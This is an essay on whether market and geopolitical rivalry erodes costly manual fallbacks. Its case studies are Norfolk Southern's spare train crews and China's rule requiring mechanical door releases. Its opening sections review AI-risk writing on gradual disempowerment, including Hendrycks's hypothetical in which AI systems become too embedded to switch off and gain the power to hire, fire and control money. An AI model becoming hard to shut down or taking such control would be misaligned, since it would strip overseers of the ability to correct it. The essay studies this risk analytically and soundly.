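# Whether market and geopolitical competition removes costly manual fallbacks

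## The argument that competition removes costly fallbacks

Organisations often keep a slower or more expensive way of doing a job so that they can carry on when their usual method fails. A restaurant whose waiters take orders on tablets may still keep paper pads behind the bar and teach each new waiter the kitchen's written shorthand. The pads cost almost nothing, but the training costs an hour or two of wages per waiter. A manager under pressure to save money could drop the training, and customers wouldn't notice until the wireless network failed. The restaurant would then have to close, while a neighbour that had kept training its staff could continue serving.

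A retained inefficiency is a cost like this, which an organisation could cut but keeps on purpose because it protects against a failure or preserves human control. The pads and the training are also a manual fallback, meaning a way for people to do a task themselves when the automated system fails or someone switches it off. Some retained inefficiencies involve no manual work. A second wireless router that keeps the tablets running if the first one fails is redundancy, meaning spare capacity or a second system that normal operation does not need. Manual fallbacks depend on skill, so they are harder to maintain than a spare router, which can still work after five years in a cupboard. A waiter who has not written an order by hand in that time will be slow and will make mistakes.

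Writers on AI risk value manual fallbacks not only for outages but also because people who can still run a hospital, a port or an army without AI can switch the AI off. If they cannot, an off switch may exist but be useless, since using it would stop the hospital too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a future AI infrastructure with today's power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt, Wang and several others argue that competition will create this dependence without anyone intending it. In this erosion argument, firms and states that keep costly fallbacks lose ground to those that do not, so the fallbacks disappear. Its recent advocates have AI in mind, but the argument is about rivalry in general and also applies to the fallbacks that railways, banks and armies had long before AI.

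### The argument in steps

The published versions are short, and none of them sets out its premises one at a time. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

1. A fallback costs money, time or performance in every ordinary year.
2. The failure it guards against comes seldom, so in most years its owner has nothing to show for the expense.
3. Customers, investors or enemies reward whoever is cheaper or faster now.
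4. Organisations that keep the fallback therefore shrink, fail, or copy the rivals that dropped it.
5. Once the skills and equipment have gone, getting them back costs far more than keeping them would have.
6. So the fallback disappears, and stays gone, unless a rule obliges every competitor to keep it.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the fullest account of how a fallback disappears, in a story that Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, labels hypothetical and speculative. Companies begin by carefully checking whatever their AI systems produce. After months or years with nothing to correct, they drop the checks to be more efficient. They then give the systems vaguer jobs, later access to bank accounts, and then the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to do the same lose to those that do.

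The story rests on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so Hendrycks applies them to AI systems. They apply equally to office routines, because some firms keep a manual procedure and others don't, most firms do next year what they did this year, and those with lower costs may grow faster. Hendrycks also describes selection among AI systems themselves, which doesn't require a rival firm. People will more often turn off a system that is easy to turn off than one so embedded in daily work that turning it off would hurt. The embedded system stays in service and becomes the model for its successors.

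Hendrycks's evidence comes from the history of AI design. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models learn from text and acquire abilities their developers did not foresee. At each step developers gained performance and gave up some transparency. This history makes it plausible that competition weakens safety properties, but it does not include a firm that kept a costly fallback and lost to one that had dropped it. Hendrycks also allows that global and economic coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competitive struggle on which the process depends.

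Two years later Hendrycks returned to the theme with Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Their argument takes four paragraphs and moves from firms to infrastructure to armies. They argue that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind. Business then speeds up, so people need still more AI to keep up, and they lose the skills they would need to take over again. A government that removed AI from its armed forces would face an enemy that had not. Each decision looks sensible because it saves time or money. They offer no data for these steps. Elsewhere they advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, so they treat competitive pressure as a reason to adopt AI as well as a danger.

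*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes the claim about firms most directly. They argue that a company that maintains strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against companies willing to cede control to AI, and might stop being competitive at all. They say much the same of states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation. They add that firms and workers stop investing in a human skill as soon as they expect a machine to take it over, so a fallback can begin to decay before the automation arrives.

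Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic about remedies than the last premise in the list above suggests. Laws that require human oversight sacrifice some economic value, and the incentive to evade them grows with the amount sacrificed. They are also much less effective if only some countries pass them, because the most powerful economies may then be the ones that gave away the most control. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. They argue from incentives, with support from the economic and political literature, and do not test the argument on any particular fallback that firms or states kept or dropped.

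Interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) provide a little evidence on how current users of AI think about human oversight. Almost all the practitioners interviewed agreed that they now keep a human in the loop, meaning that a machine cannot complete a given action until a person approves it. Many expected to loosen supervision later. One, from the energy industry, wanted to gradually remove the human as confidence in the system grew. The exception was a defence project where national law makes people responsible for lethal decisions, so a person must stay involved however capable the technology becomes. The law's effect fits the erosion argument well, but the energy practitioner's reason fits it less well because it was growing confidence in the system rather than pressure from rivals.

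A fallback can also stop working while a company still pays for it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI erodes the abilities people need to oversee it. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation and offers some design advice, but no new measurements. If they are right, a company may keep paying a reviewer to approve each action and discover only when it needs the reviewer's judgment that the reviewer can no longer do the job.

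### What economists made of selection by markets

The idea that competition eliminates costly practices is much older than the debate over AI. Armen Alchian gave it its modern form in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms cannot maximise profit when the future is uncertain, but that economists do not need to assume firms maximise profit. Unprofitable firms disappear, leaving those that happened to make a profit, and others imitate whatever seems to have worked. Alchian compared firms to travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. After a while, only the travellers on that road are still moving, although none of them knew where the petrol was.

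Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a business whose habits come close to maximising its returns will prosper and be able to expand, while one whose habits do not will lose resources and can survive only with continued support from outside. Economists may therefore treat the firms they see as if they maximised returns. Applied to fallbacks, this argument implies nearly the opposite of what the AI writers fear. If a fallback saves its owner more than it costs, the firms that keep it should do better, so competition would remove waste but not sensible precautions.

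Alchian argued that a firm survives on the profit it actually makes, which can come from luck as well as judgement. He observed that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful. A firm that skips a fallback and has no disaster is lucky in this sense, and competitors looking for practices to copy may skip the fallback too.

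Sidney Winter criticised Friedman's inference in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and, with Richard Nelson, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Selection can favour a way of working only if firms stick to it long enough for their profits to reflect it. Profitable firms must also expand, which some choose not to do. The better way of working must already exist somewhere in the industry, and conditions must stay stable long enough for selection to take effect. A further objection is that competition tests only what firms do in the circumstances that actually arise. A fallback for an emergency that has not occurred earns nothing and costs money to maintain, so a firm's survival through calm years is poor evidence of how it would fare in a crisis.

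These objections weaken both predictions. If selection is slow and patchy, costly habits can last for decades in firms that earn enough to survive, and fallbacks may last too. For the same reason, nobody can count on the market to preserve a fallback that is worth its cost. Winter's points apply even more strongly to states, because states seldom disappear and the wars that would test an army's fallbacks are infrequent. Governments that give up human control under pressure from rivals will mostly do so because they expect to lose otherwise, so their decisions depend heavily on what they believe about the other side.

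### A worked example

A fallback can be worth having and still look like waste. Suppose a firm spends 1% of its revenue each year on a fallback that completely prevents the loss from a disruption. The disruption has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost an unprotected firm 80% of a year's revenue. The fallback saves an average of 0.02 × 80%, or 1.6% of revenue a year, so the firm is better off by an average of 0.6% of revenue a year after paying for it.

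A rival without the fallback would have about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of going ten years with no disruption. In that case it would save a tenth of a year's revenue and lose nothing, and anyone who compared the two firms' accounts would call it the better-run company. Otherwise it would end the decade behind, usually by around 70% of a year's revenue. Waiting longer would not soon settle which firm chose better, because the chance that the rival has met no disruption stays above one half for 34 years, far longer than most chief executives stay in the job.

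Whether the rival's good luck drives the careful firm out depends on profit margins and on whether disruptions hit firms separately or together, which the averages don't show. One per cent of revenue is a twentieth of the profit of a company with a 20% margin, but half the profit of a company with a 2% margin. If fifty unprotected firms faced independent risks, there would be about one disruption a year, and the whole industry could learn from it. If a single cause would disrupt all fifty at once, they would all look well run until it happened.

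The possibility of bankruptcy makes the fallback worth less to the firm's owners. Suppose their stake is worth 40% of a year's revenue. They cannot lose more than that, so creditors and employees bear the rest of an 80% loss. To the owners, the fallback is now worth only 0.02 × 40%, or 0.8% a year, which is less than the 1% it costs. They have good reason to drop it, although it still saves the firm and its creditors, taken together, more than it costs. If an insurer charged unprotected firms a yearly premium for their rare losses, the risk would appear in their accounts even in ordinary years, and rivals and investors could see it.

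Now suppose the fallback costs 2% of revenue, and a disruption also causes customers, neighbours and other firms losses equal to 150% of the firm's revenue. The private benefit, what the fallback saves the firm itself, is still 1.6% of revenue. The social benefit, what it saves the firm and everyone else combined, is 0.02 × (80% + 150%), or 4.6%.

| Share of one year's revenue, per year | Cheap fallback, no harm to outsiders | Dearer fallback, harm to outsiders |
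|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fallback | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Private benefit | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Net gain to the firm | +0.6% | −0.4% |
| Social benefit | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Net gain to society | +0.6% | +2.6% |

A firm drops the cheap fallback only if somebody misjudges the risk or does not have to bear it, so better information might save it. A well-informed firm with patient owners would drop the more expensive fallback even without competition. Competition still matters in that case because it reduces the profits that could absorb the loss from keeping the fallback. A monopolist with comfortable profits can carry a loss of 0.4% a year out of habit, professional pride or fear of a scandal, but a firm with thin margins may not be able to.

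### Models of reliability and automation

Economists have worked out the gap between private and social benefit in some detail for supply chains. In the model of Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2021), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, every firm needs m different inputs made to its own specification, and has n possible suppliers for each. Any one supply link works with probability x. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce. If suppliers can produce with probability r, the firm can produce with probability

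(1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ.

Here xr is the chance that a given supplier delivers, and the inner bracket turns this into the chance that at least one of the n suppliers does. The result is raised to the power m because the firm needs all its inputs at once. Suppliers have suppliers of their own, so the formula applies again at each stage of the chain.

When a firm needs two inputs and each has two possible suppliers, the formula predicts that production collapses along a long supply chain if links work less than about 84% of the time. If links work 90% of the time, about 97% of firms can produce, however long the chain. If they work 80% of the time, the share falls to 74% at the fifth stage, 42% at the tenth and almost zero by the fifteenth.

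Firms in the model choose how much to spend on strengthening their supply links, for example by visiting suppliers or finding more of them. Elliott and colleagues identify two reasons why they spend too little. A firm that stays open gives its customers more value than they pay for, and it also keeps in business the firms that buy from it, and the firms that buy from those. It collects only part of these gains. Competition, however, encourages firms to spend more on reliability than its social value would justify, because a firm that can deliver when a competitor cannot takes the competitor's sales, which for society are partly a transfer between sellers. Elliott and colleagues prove that firms still underinvest on balance in every equilibrium in which they all invest the same positive amount.

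That pull towards reliability is one way competition favours fallbacks, and the AI-risk writers leave it out. On the night of the outage, the restaurant with trained waiters serves its own customers and some of its neighbour's. The fewer competitors keep a fallback, the more such business goes to those that still have one, which ought to slow the erosion. But in an extension of the model, new firms can enter the market. They drive profits down, each firm then has less reason to pay for strong links, and the process can continue until the network sits at the edge of the cliff. There, a slight general shock such as tighter credit or slower courts brings production down. A planner who set every firm's spending would never choose that position. Modest subsidies raise the share of firms able to produce but hardly change the strength of the links, so the network stays fragile.

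Ferrari and Pesaresi (2026), in *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, suppliers choose how closely to tailor a part to particular buyers. A more specialised part is worth more but fits fewer buyers, so when a supplier fails, the buyer takes longer to find a replacement. If an electric car maker cannot get a battery that fits, the firms that make its tyres and cameras lose its orders too, and the battery maker does not consider those losses when designing the battery. Supply chains therefore end up more productive in normal times and slower to recover than society would want. Ferrari and Pesaresi find that common compatibility standards generally help.

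These models reveal little about how much the number of rivals matters. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) focuses on that number in a model of automation and consumer demand. Workers replaced by AI spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the sector. Each of N identical firms chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm s and removes ℓ of spending from the sector, but the firm itself loses only ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to automate, with the difficulty rising at a rate k. A firm maximising its own profit therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. Firms maximising their combined profit would count all of ℓ and automate only (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is zero for a monopolist and grows with each additional competitor.

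In the paper's illustrative example, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. With the wage and k both set to 1, s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. A monopolist then automates 35% of its tasks, two competitors automate 52.5% each, and ten automate 66.5% each. In a very fragmented industry the share approaches 70%, twice what would be best for the firms as a group. Firms that foresee this outcome still automate just as much, because each firm's most profitable level of automation is the same whatever the others do.

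The harm in this model is lost demand, and the arithmetic carries over to fallbacks only when firms share the damage from losing them. If ten hospitals drew on one pool of nurses able to work without software, a hospital that stopped training such nurses would bear about a tenth of the damage, and less if more hospitals shared the pool. The arithmetic does not apply to a fallback that mainly protects its owner. The basic version also does not show firms failing because they resist automation, since all firms sell the same quantity at the same price and none loses customers by automating less than the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas come closer to showing this in a variant where AI raises output per task, which lets a firm that automates further than its rivals take sales from them. All the firms try this, the gains cancel, and automation rises further above the joint optimum. The paper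 also cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon (2025) that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to motivate as AI grows more reliable, which would raise the cost of one kind of fallback just as confidence in the machines was rising.

In the same model, if seven of ten firms set their automation jointly for their combined benefit, they automate 45.5% of tasks instead of 66.5%. The other three stay at 66.5% and profit from the restraint of the seven. The seven still automate more than the 35% that would be best for all ten, because they have no reason to count the harm they do to the other three. Only a pact of all ten brings automation down to 35%, and each member of a voluntary pact would gain by breaking it.

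A mandate, a binding rule that requires a fallback or a safety margin, can discourage the competitors it covers from abandoning that protection, but it cannot by itself restrain those it does not cover. Its effectiveness therefore depends on its reach, the share of an actor's real competitors who are subject to the same rule. A city ordinance for restaurants covers nearly all of a restaurant's competitors, while a national rule may cover hardly any of the competitors of a manufacturer that sells worldwide. AI developers' pledges to pause and laws that one country passes alone may also have too little reach.

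### What would count against the argument

The disappearance of a fallback is weak evidence that competition removed it. A state monopoly may cut its spare equipment to meet a budget, and an engineer may retire a manual procedure because the machine has not failed for years. Better evidence would be a rival that gained by operating without the fallback, or investors and customers who cited such a rival when they pressed for the cut. It would also help to know whether the fallback was worth its cost to anyone. If it was not, its loss is the ordinary removal of waste that Friedman had in mind.

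The erosion argument predicts that fallbacks will last where a rule requires every competitor to keep them. A fallback that lasts without any rule is a counterexample only if it has an appreciable cost, competition is strong, and its owners have had the time and freedom to drop it. Such a fallback might last, for example, because its owner judges the private benefit correctly and is willing to wait for it, or because customers insist on the fallback and pay for it.

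Sometimes a fallback pays for itself in ordinary years. *Strategic Formation and Reliability of Supply Chain Networks* (Amelkin and Vohra, 2020) gives a theoretical example in which competing retailers choose their suppliers. If the only risk is that a supplier may fail to deliver, the retailers all choose the same one, which gives them low prices when it delivers and little to pay when it does not. When the model also includes congestion, which makes an overloaded supplier costly to use, the retailers spread their orders and form a network that withstands failures well, although none of them pays for resilience as such. A real case of this kind would be evidence against the prediction that unprotected fallbacks vanish, but not against the claim about fallbacks that are purely a cost until a failure occurs.

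Rules that bind only some competitors provide a sharper test, because the competitors outside the rule show what the others might have done without it. If the erosion argument holds, firms or states under such a rule should lose customers, contracts or battles to those outside it, move their operations, lobby for exemptions, or comply on paper only, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. If they keep the fallback in working order for years and hold their position against rivals who never had to keep one, then the fallback cost less than its opponents claimed, or it benefited its owners, or competition was weaker than the argument requires.

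## Spare train crews at Norfolk Southern

In December 2022 Norfolk Southern, one of the largest freight railways in the United States, announced that it would keep its train crews on the payroll when traffic fell. Railways usually take them off the payroll. Spare crews are a form of redundancy, since the company pays engineers and conductors it does not need during a slump so that it can run enough trains when freight returns. Although no machine was about to replace these crews, the case bears on the erosion argument because investors publicly attacked the policy and named the rivals they wanted the company to copy.

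### How railways came to run lean

When freight declines, US railways furlough crews, sending them home without pay and expecting them to return when called. The saving soon lowers the operating ratio, which is a railway's operating costs as a share of its revenue. A lower ratio means a wider profit margin, and investors compare railways by this number so closely that the independent analyst Anthony Hatch speaks of a "Cult of the Operating Ratio".

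The big US railways reduced their operating ratios through precision scheduled railroading. *Norfolk Southern shareholders elect 3 directors nominated by activist* (Funk, 2024) describes this as running fewer, longer trains on a tighter schedule and switching cars between trains less often. A railway run this way needs fewer workers, locomotives and cars. Norfolk Southern adopted a version in 2019 and had cut its operating ratio by 5.3 points by late 2022.

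The pandemic showed the problem with keeping so few spare crews. Railways furloughed crews in 2020, and many did not return when freight quickly recovered. At the end of 2022, about a quarter of Norfolk Southern's crew locations were still short of staff, according to FreightWaves' *Norfolk Southern moving away from furloughs to help improve labor relations*.

### The case for spare crews

Norfolk Southern's chief executive, Alan Shaw, argued in *Remarks From President & CEO Alan Shaw* (2022) that furloughs lose money over a full business cycle. He gave investors a hypothetical example in which the company furloughs 5% of its train crews for a year during a downturn. This saves about $35 million, or 0.3 points of operating ratio. When freight recovers, only 45% of the furloughed workers come back. Replacing the rest takes at least six months and costs about $10 million, at $50,000 a person.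 Meanwhile, the shortage slows the whole network, which adds about $160 million a year in costs, and the railway misses around 5% of its potential traffic, worth $600 million in revenue.

Bill Stephens, a columnist at Trains magazine, added up these figures in *Norfolk Southern CEO Alan Shaw's winning formula* (Stephens, 2023) and calculated that furloughs meant to save $35 million end up costing $770 million. That total is only illustrative, because Shaw took his figures for disruption from the aftermath of the pandemic, which was not an ordinary downturn, and the reported figures vary. Three months after Stephens's column, *With resilience railroading, NS seeks to head in a more customer-centric, always-solid-service* (Stagl, 2023) gave the cost of recalling and replacing workers as $40 million instead of $10 million.

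The total also mixes revenue with costs. If carrying the missed freight would have cost 65 cents per dollar of revenue, the $600 million in lost revenue amounts to $210 million in lost profit. The full cost of the furlough is then $380 million. It could be higher, since track costs much the same whether or not the freight moves. Even $380 million is more than ten times the saving, so Shaw's conclusion still holds.

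It is more sensitive to how long slumps last and how they end. As in the earlier example of a rare disruption, the expense is certain but the benefit is not, because the company must pay the $35 million again in every year of a slump and not every slump ends in a sudden surge. If one in four did, the average loss avoided would be $95 million, less than the cost of keeping the crews through three lean years.

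Shaw's policy partly allowed for this. In short downturns the company would use the slack to train conductors as engineers and qualify crews on new routes, so it would get some benefit from their wages even if no surge came. In a long recession it would still furlough people but pay them incentives to return.

### Why investors turned against it

Several analysts at first endorsed the plan in notes quoted in *Wall Street analysts welcome Norfolk Southern's service and growth plan* (Stephens, 2022), though they expected shareholders to want proof. One argued that railways had little choice, because regulators angry about the crew shortages might otherwise step in. The board removed the operating ratio from the formula for executives' 2023 pay.

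On 3 February 2023, less than two months after Shaw's speech, a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous materials derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. The accident eventually cost the company more than $1 billion, including a $600 million settlement with nearby residents. Freight was also weak that year, and Norfolk Southern's shares did worse than those of any other large railway. Its fourth-quarter operating ratio was 73.7%, against 64.1% at CSX, its main rival in the east, and 60.9% at Union Pacific, according to FreightWaves' *Norfolk Southern's weak Q4, deteriorating OR draw Wall Street criticism*. Shaw promised to improve the ratio by 1 to 1.5 points a year. An analyst at Deutsche Bank replied that every other railway expected to do the same, so the gap would remain.

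Ancora Holdings, an investment firm in Cleveland, then set out to replace Shaw and take control of the board. It promised an operating ratio of 57% within three years, 10.4 points better than Norfolk Southern's 2023 figure, as Stephens (2024) reported in *Activist investor group would put Norfolk Southern back on PSR path*. Ancora blamed the spare-crew strategy for the company's poor results. It argued that nobody can predict how long a freight slump will last or how strong the recovery will be, so keeping crews and locomotives ready makes no financial sense. Jim Barber, its candidate for chief executive and a former chief operating officer of the parcel company UPS, compared the policy to keeping UPS's holiday workers on the payroll all year.

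The comparison with UPS shows where the two sides differed. A parcel company can hire seasonal workers every autumn, so it loses little by letting them go, but a railway needs six months or more to replace a conductor, and the surge may be over by then. Ancora's point about unpredictability therefore also supports keeping spare crews, because a railway that cannot foresee a recovery cannot start hiring in time for it.

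Ancora's strongest evidence was the gap in operating ratio between Norfolk Southern and CSX, which it put at 9 points. Spare crews can explain only a small part of that gap. By Ancora's count, Norfolk Southern had about 800 more train-crew employees than CSX. At about $93,000 a year each, the cost implied by Shaw's example, they would add roughly 0.6 points to the operating ratio even if the railway needed none of them. Ancora also expected to save $415 million a year on surplus locomotives and freight cars. Stephens (2024), *Norfolk Southern questions operational data behind activist investor plan*, reports that the company disputed these estimates and put the possible saving on cars at $135 million, not $250 million.

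The derailment makes the rest of the gap hard to interpret. The 2023 ratio that Ancora started from already excluded the derailment's direct costs, so they don't explain the distance to Ancora's target. The indirect effects were large, however. For more than five months the company had to run traffic on its main line between Chicago and New Jersey over a single slow track at the accident site. After another derailment in Ohio it also restricted the length of its trains, which slowed them and kept cars in yards for longer. On the other hand, Morgan Stanley's analysts observed that the gap with other railways was growing as the accident receded. But Norfolk Southern had suffered more bouts of congestion since 2014 than any other large US railway, so some of its problems predated both the derailment and the policy.

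The policy also did not get a fair test. In early 2023 the company was still filling vacancies, so many terminals had no surplus crews to keep. The recovery that was supposed to repay the expense did not arrive in 2023 or 2024.

### The fight for the board

Shaw began making concessions before shareholders voted. In March 2024 he hired John Orr, a specialist in precision scheduled railroading, as chief operating officer, and paid the rival railway that employed Orr $25 million to release him. In April the board gave the operating ratio a 30% weight in executives' bonuses, more than any other component (Stephens, 2024, *Norfolk Southern prunes intermodal network and puts focus on operating ratio improvement*). The company also dropped 53 little-used container routes and set a target of an operating ratio below 60% by 2026, provided that freight recovered. Shaw insisted that "The strategy is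 the same" (Stephens, 2024, *The Trains Interview*). That may have been true of crews, but executives now had a financial reason to spend less on them.

Unions and customers were split between Ancora and Shaw. Funk (2024), in *Activist investors aiming to take over Norfolk Southern gain momentum*, lists Ancora's supporters, including Glass Lewis, a firm that advises large investors how to vote, and the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, one of the railway's biggest customers. Two large unions, representing engineers and track workers, also backed Ancora, and the engineers' union had obtained a promise of better work rules. Eleven other rail unions, several regulators and some customers supported Shaw.

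On 9 May 2024 shareholders elected three of Ancora's seven nominees to the 13-member board and voted out its chair, but Shaw kept his job. The share price rose sharply when Ancora announced its campaign and fell by nearly 4% on the morning of the result. Investors as a group evidently expected Ancora's plan to make them more money, but it is unclear from the price how much of that expectation was based on cutting crews.

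### Shareholders or shippers?

In the erosion argument, pressure can come from customers or investors. A company that loses customers loses the income that pays for its spare capacity, but disappointed investors can force out managers even when the company has plenty of income. Norfolk Southern faced pressure from investors. It earned $527 million in the last quarter of 2023, the quarter that provoked the analysts, and Ancora itself said that traffic had been growing since the previous summer. In 2024 volume rose by 5%, though revenue was flat.

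Shippers had left earlier, for the opposite reason. During the crew shortages of 2022, one major customer moved more than 40% of its rail freight to trucks, and a quarter of its normal rail volume was still moving by truck two years later, according to *Rail industry's future hinges on outcome of proxy fight at Norfolk Southern* (Stephens, 2024). Railways once carried all or nearly all of what paper mills shipped by land, and now carry 40% to 50%. Mark George, who later succeeded Shaw, blamed repeated service crises for losses like these. He told an investor conference that trucks often cost more but were more reliable.

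Shaw also cited a survey in which 86% of the customers who responded favoured his strategy and none favoured Ancora's. He was campaigning for votes at the time and did not say how many customers had responded. Still, there is little sign that customers other than Cleveland-Cliffs pressed for leaner operation, and competition from trucks gave the railway a reason to keep spare crews.

Rival railways mattered in this case mainly as a benchmark for investors. CSX could put pressure on Norfolk Southern without taking any of its customers. If CSX reported a lower operating ratio, investors could ask why Norfolk Southern's was higher. Such comparisons give more weight to savings that show up every quarter than to losses that come every few years. Shaw said railway service crises usually come three to four years apart, about as long as Ancora's plan was meant to take.

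### What became of the policy

In September 2024 the board dismissed Shaw over an inappropriate relationship with the company's chief legal officer, a matter unrelated to crews, and promoted George, the chief financial officer, to replace him. Two months later Ancora agreed to drop plans for another proxy fight, and the company added a seat to its board.

Under George, the company cut costs faster than it had promised. Its operating ratio, excluding the effects of the derailment, fell to 65.8% in 2024 and 63.4% in the first half of 2025. Stephens (2025), in *Norfolk Southern bounces back under CEO Mark George*, reports that the company reduced employment through attrition, not replacing everyone who left. He mentions neither crew furloughs nor a formal end to Shaw's policy. Attrition is easier on workers than furloughs, but it can shrink a reserve of crews just as much, and unlike furloughed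 workers, those who leave cannot be recalled.

George still supported the idea behind the reserve after Shaw's departure and the proxy fight. In September 2025 he said that railways had trimmed too far and must keep "buffers" of crews and locomotives for bad weather and surges in demand, as Stephens (2025) reported in *NS CEO says the rail industry has turned corner on service*. His version was vaguer, however, and did not commit the company to a particular number of people. Demand for rail freight picked up across much of the economy in 2026, but by then it could not test the original policy because the company had been reducing its workforce.

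CSX took a harder line on staffing after Ancora targeted it. In 2025 Ancora pressed CSX to remove its chief executive, citing poor returns, poor operations and the lack of a merger, and the company replaced him that September. In January 2026 CSX furloughed 193 conductors and laid off 166 managers, according to Trains' *CSX lays off 166 managerial workers, furloughs conductors*. The new chief executive attributed the management cuts to economic conditions, so Ancora's part in the furloughs is uncertain.

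A merger may give Norfolk Southern's crews a stronger promise. In 2025 Union Pacific, which operates in the west, proposed to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion. To win the support of SMART-TD, the largest rail union, the companies guaranteed that train and yard workers at both railways would face no involuntary furloughs for the rest of their careers if the deal goes through. Unlike Shaw's policy, this guarantee is a contract, so a later chief executive could not drop it to please investors. But it protects only current workers and does not oblige the merged railway to replace them when they retire.

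The guarantee depends on the Surface Transportation Board, the federal regulator of railways. Union Pacific (2026) announced that the board had unanimously refused in September 2026 to dismiss the application without a review. BNSF, CPKC and CSX opposed the merger, which would give one company more than 40% of US rail traffic, while Canadian National came to support it after winning concessions, according to Funk (2026), in *Union Pacific picks up Canadian National's support for its plan to acquire*. In late November 2026 the two companies were still making their case to the industry, and the board had not decided.

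## Mechanical door releases in electric cars

Norfolk Southern's managers were free to give up spare crews because no rule required them, but China has made a rule to restore a manual fallback in cars. In an ordinary car, pulling the door handle moves a rod or cable that opens the latch holding the door shut. Many electric cars open the latch with a motor instead, and some of their makers hid the mechanical release or left it out. From January 2027, China will require new models to have a mechanical release on both sides of every door except the tailgate. The United States and the European Union have no such rule yet.

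### What happens when the power fails

In a car with electronic latches, pressing a button runs a small motor that opens the door. On many models, the outside handle lies flush with the bodywork until another motor pushes it out for an approaching driver. Both motors can lose power in a crash or through a failure of the 12-volt system, which is separate from the large battery that drives the wheels. The button then does nothing, the outside handle may stay inside the door, and rescuers have to break a window.

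A mechanical release is a lever connected to the latch, so the force of a person's hand opens the door. It helps only people who can find it. The 2022 Tesla Model 3 has an unlabeled lever just ahead of the window switches on each front door and no mechanical release on the rear doors, according to *ODI Resume* (2026). That document is a ruling by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, on a driver's petition about the model. Some other Teslas have a rear release, but passengers must remove a speaker cover and pull a cable to use it, according to Michigan Public's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026).

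The Model 3's manual tells owners to use the mechanical release lever only when the power is off or they otherwise need it. Most people will therefore never practise using it, and they may first look for it in a car filling with smoke. A single handle that worked the latch both electrically and mechanically would solve this, because people would make the same movement in an emergency as they do every day. Tesla said in September 2025 that it was working on such a design.

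### The deaths and the investigations

Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls 3 Million EVs in China Over Door Handle Safety* (2026) cites a Bloomberg News count of at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents. Bloomberg included cases in which a Tesla had crashed and caught fire and the occupants or rescuers could not open its doors. That definition excludes other makes and people who escaped through a window. It may include some people who would have died even if the doors had opened, but in several cases the occupants survived the impact and died in the fire that followed.

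Other makers' cars have had similar accidents. Three university students died in a Xiaomi SU7 in China in 2025, and another SU7 caught fire that October with doors that would not open properly. CarExpert describes a European crash in which firefighters could not work a car's electric handles and three people died. Families have sued Tesla over a crash in Wisconsin that killed all five people in a Model S and over the deaths of two students in a Cybertruck near San Francisco.

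Such accidents are rare enough that they barely appear in a regulator's files. The petition about the 2022 Model 3 came from an owner who said that his car lost power in a crash and that he could not find the release. He climbed out through a rear window after the car caught fire. NHTSA searched its complaints about the roughly 179,000 cars of that model year and found no match except his own. In July 2026 it declined to open a defect investigation. It also found that the car broke no rule, because the federal standard for doors is meant to keep them shut in a crash so that people are not thrown out, and it does not specify where an emergency release should be or how to label it.

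NHTSA opened an investigation into the Tesla Model Y in September 2025, after parents reported children trapped in the back seat when the 12-volt system failed. A dead battery in a car park is far more common than a crash followed by a fire, and it leaves witnesses who can report the fault.

### Why makers changed the handles

Tesla made the flush electronic handle popular, and its rivals adopted it. By 2026 Audi, BMW, Ford, Volvo and several other makers sold cars with electronic handles in the United States. In China, hidden handles reportedly appeared on about 60% of the 100 best-selling new-energy models (battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids). That figure overstates how many had no mechanical fallback, since a hidden handle can have a mechanical release. By the same figure, about 40 of the models had ordinary handles, so a maker could evidently keep them and still sell plenty of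 cars.

Makers and commentators usually say the design increases range, because a smoother body meets less air resistance. That could justify a flush handle on the outside of the door, but it cannot explain the inside handle, which does not affect airflow around the car. An outside handle can also be flush without being electronic. InsideEVs reports that the versions of BMW's i3 and iX3 made for China have flush mechanical handles with a recess for the fingers.

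Cost does not explain the outside handle well either, because a handle that slides out by itself needs a motor that a plain handle does not. Leaving out a lever and cable inside a rear door saves money, but probably little per car.

Styling and imitation fit the evidence better. TechNode recounts that hidden handles came to distinguish electric cars from petrol cars, and that makers advertised them as advanced technology. In Transport Topics' *China to Ban Hidden Door Handles on Cars Starting in 2027* (2026), Chris Liu, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says that premium makers treat them as "a design and aerodynamic statement". This resembles the copying of successful firms that Alchian described.

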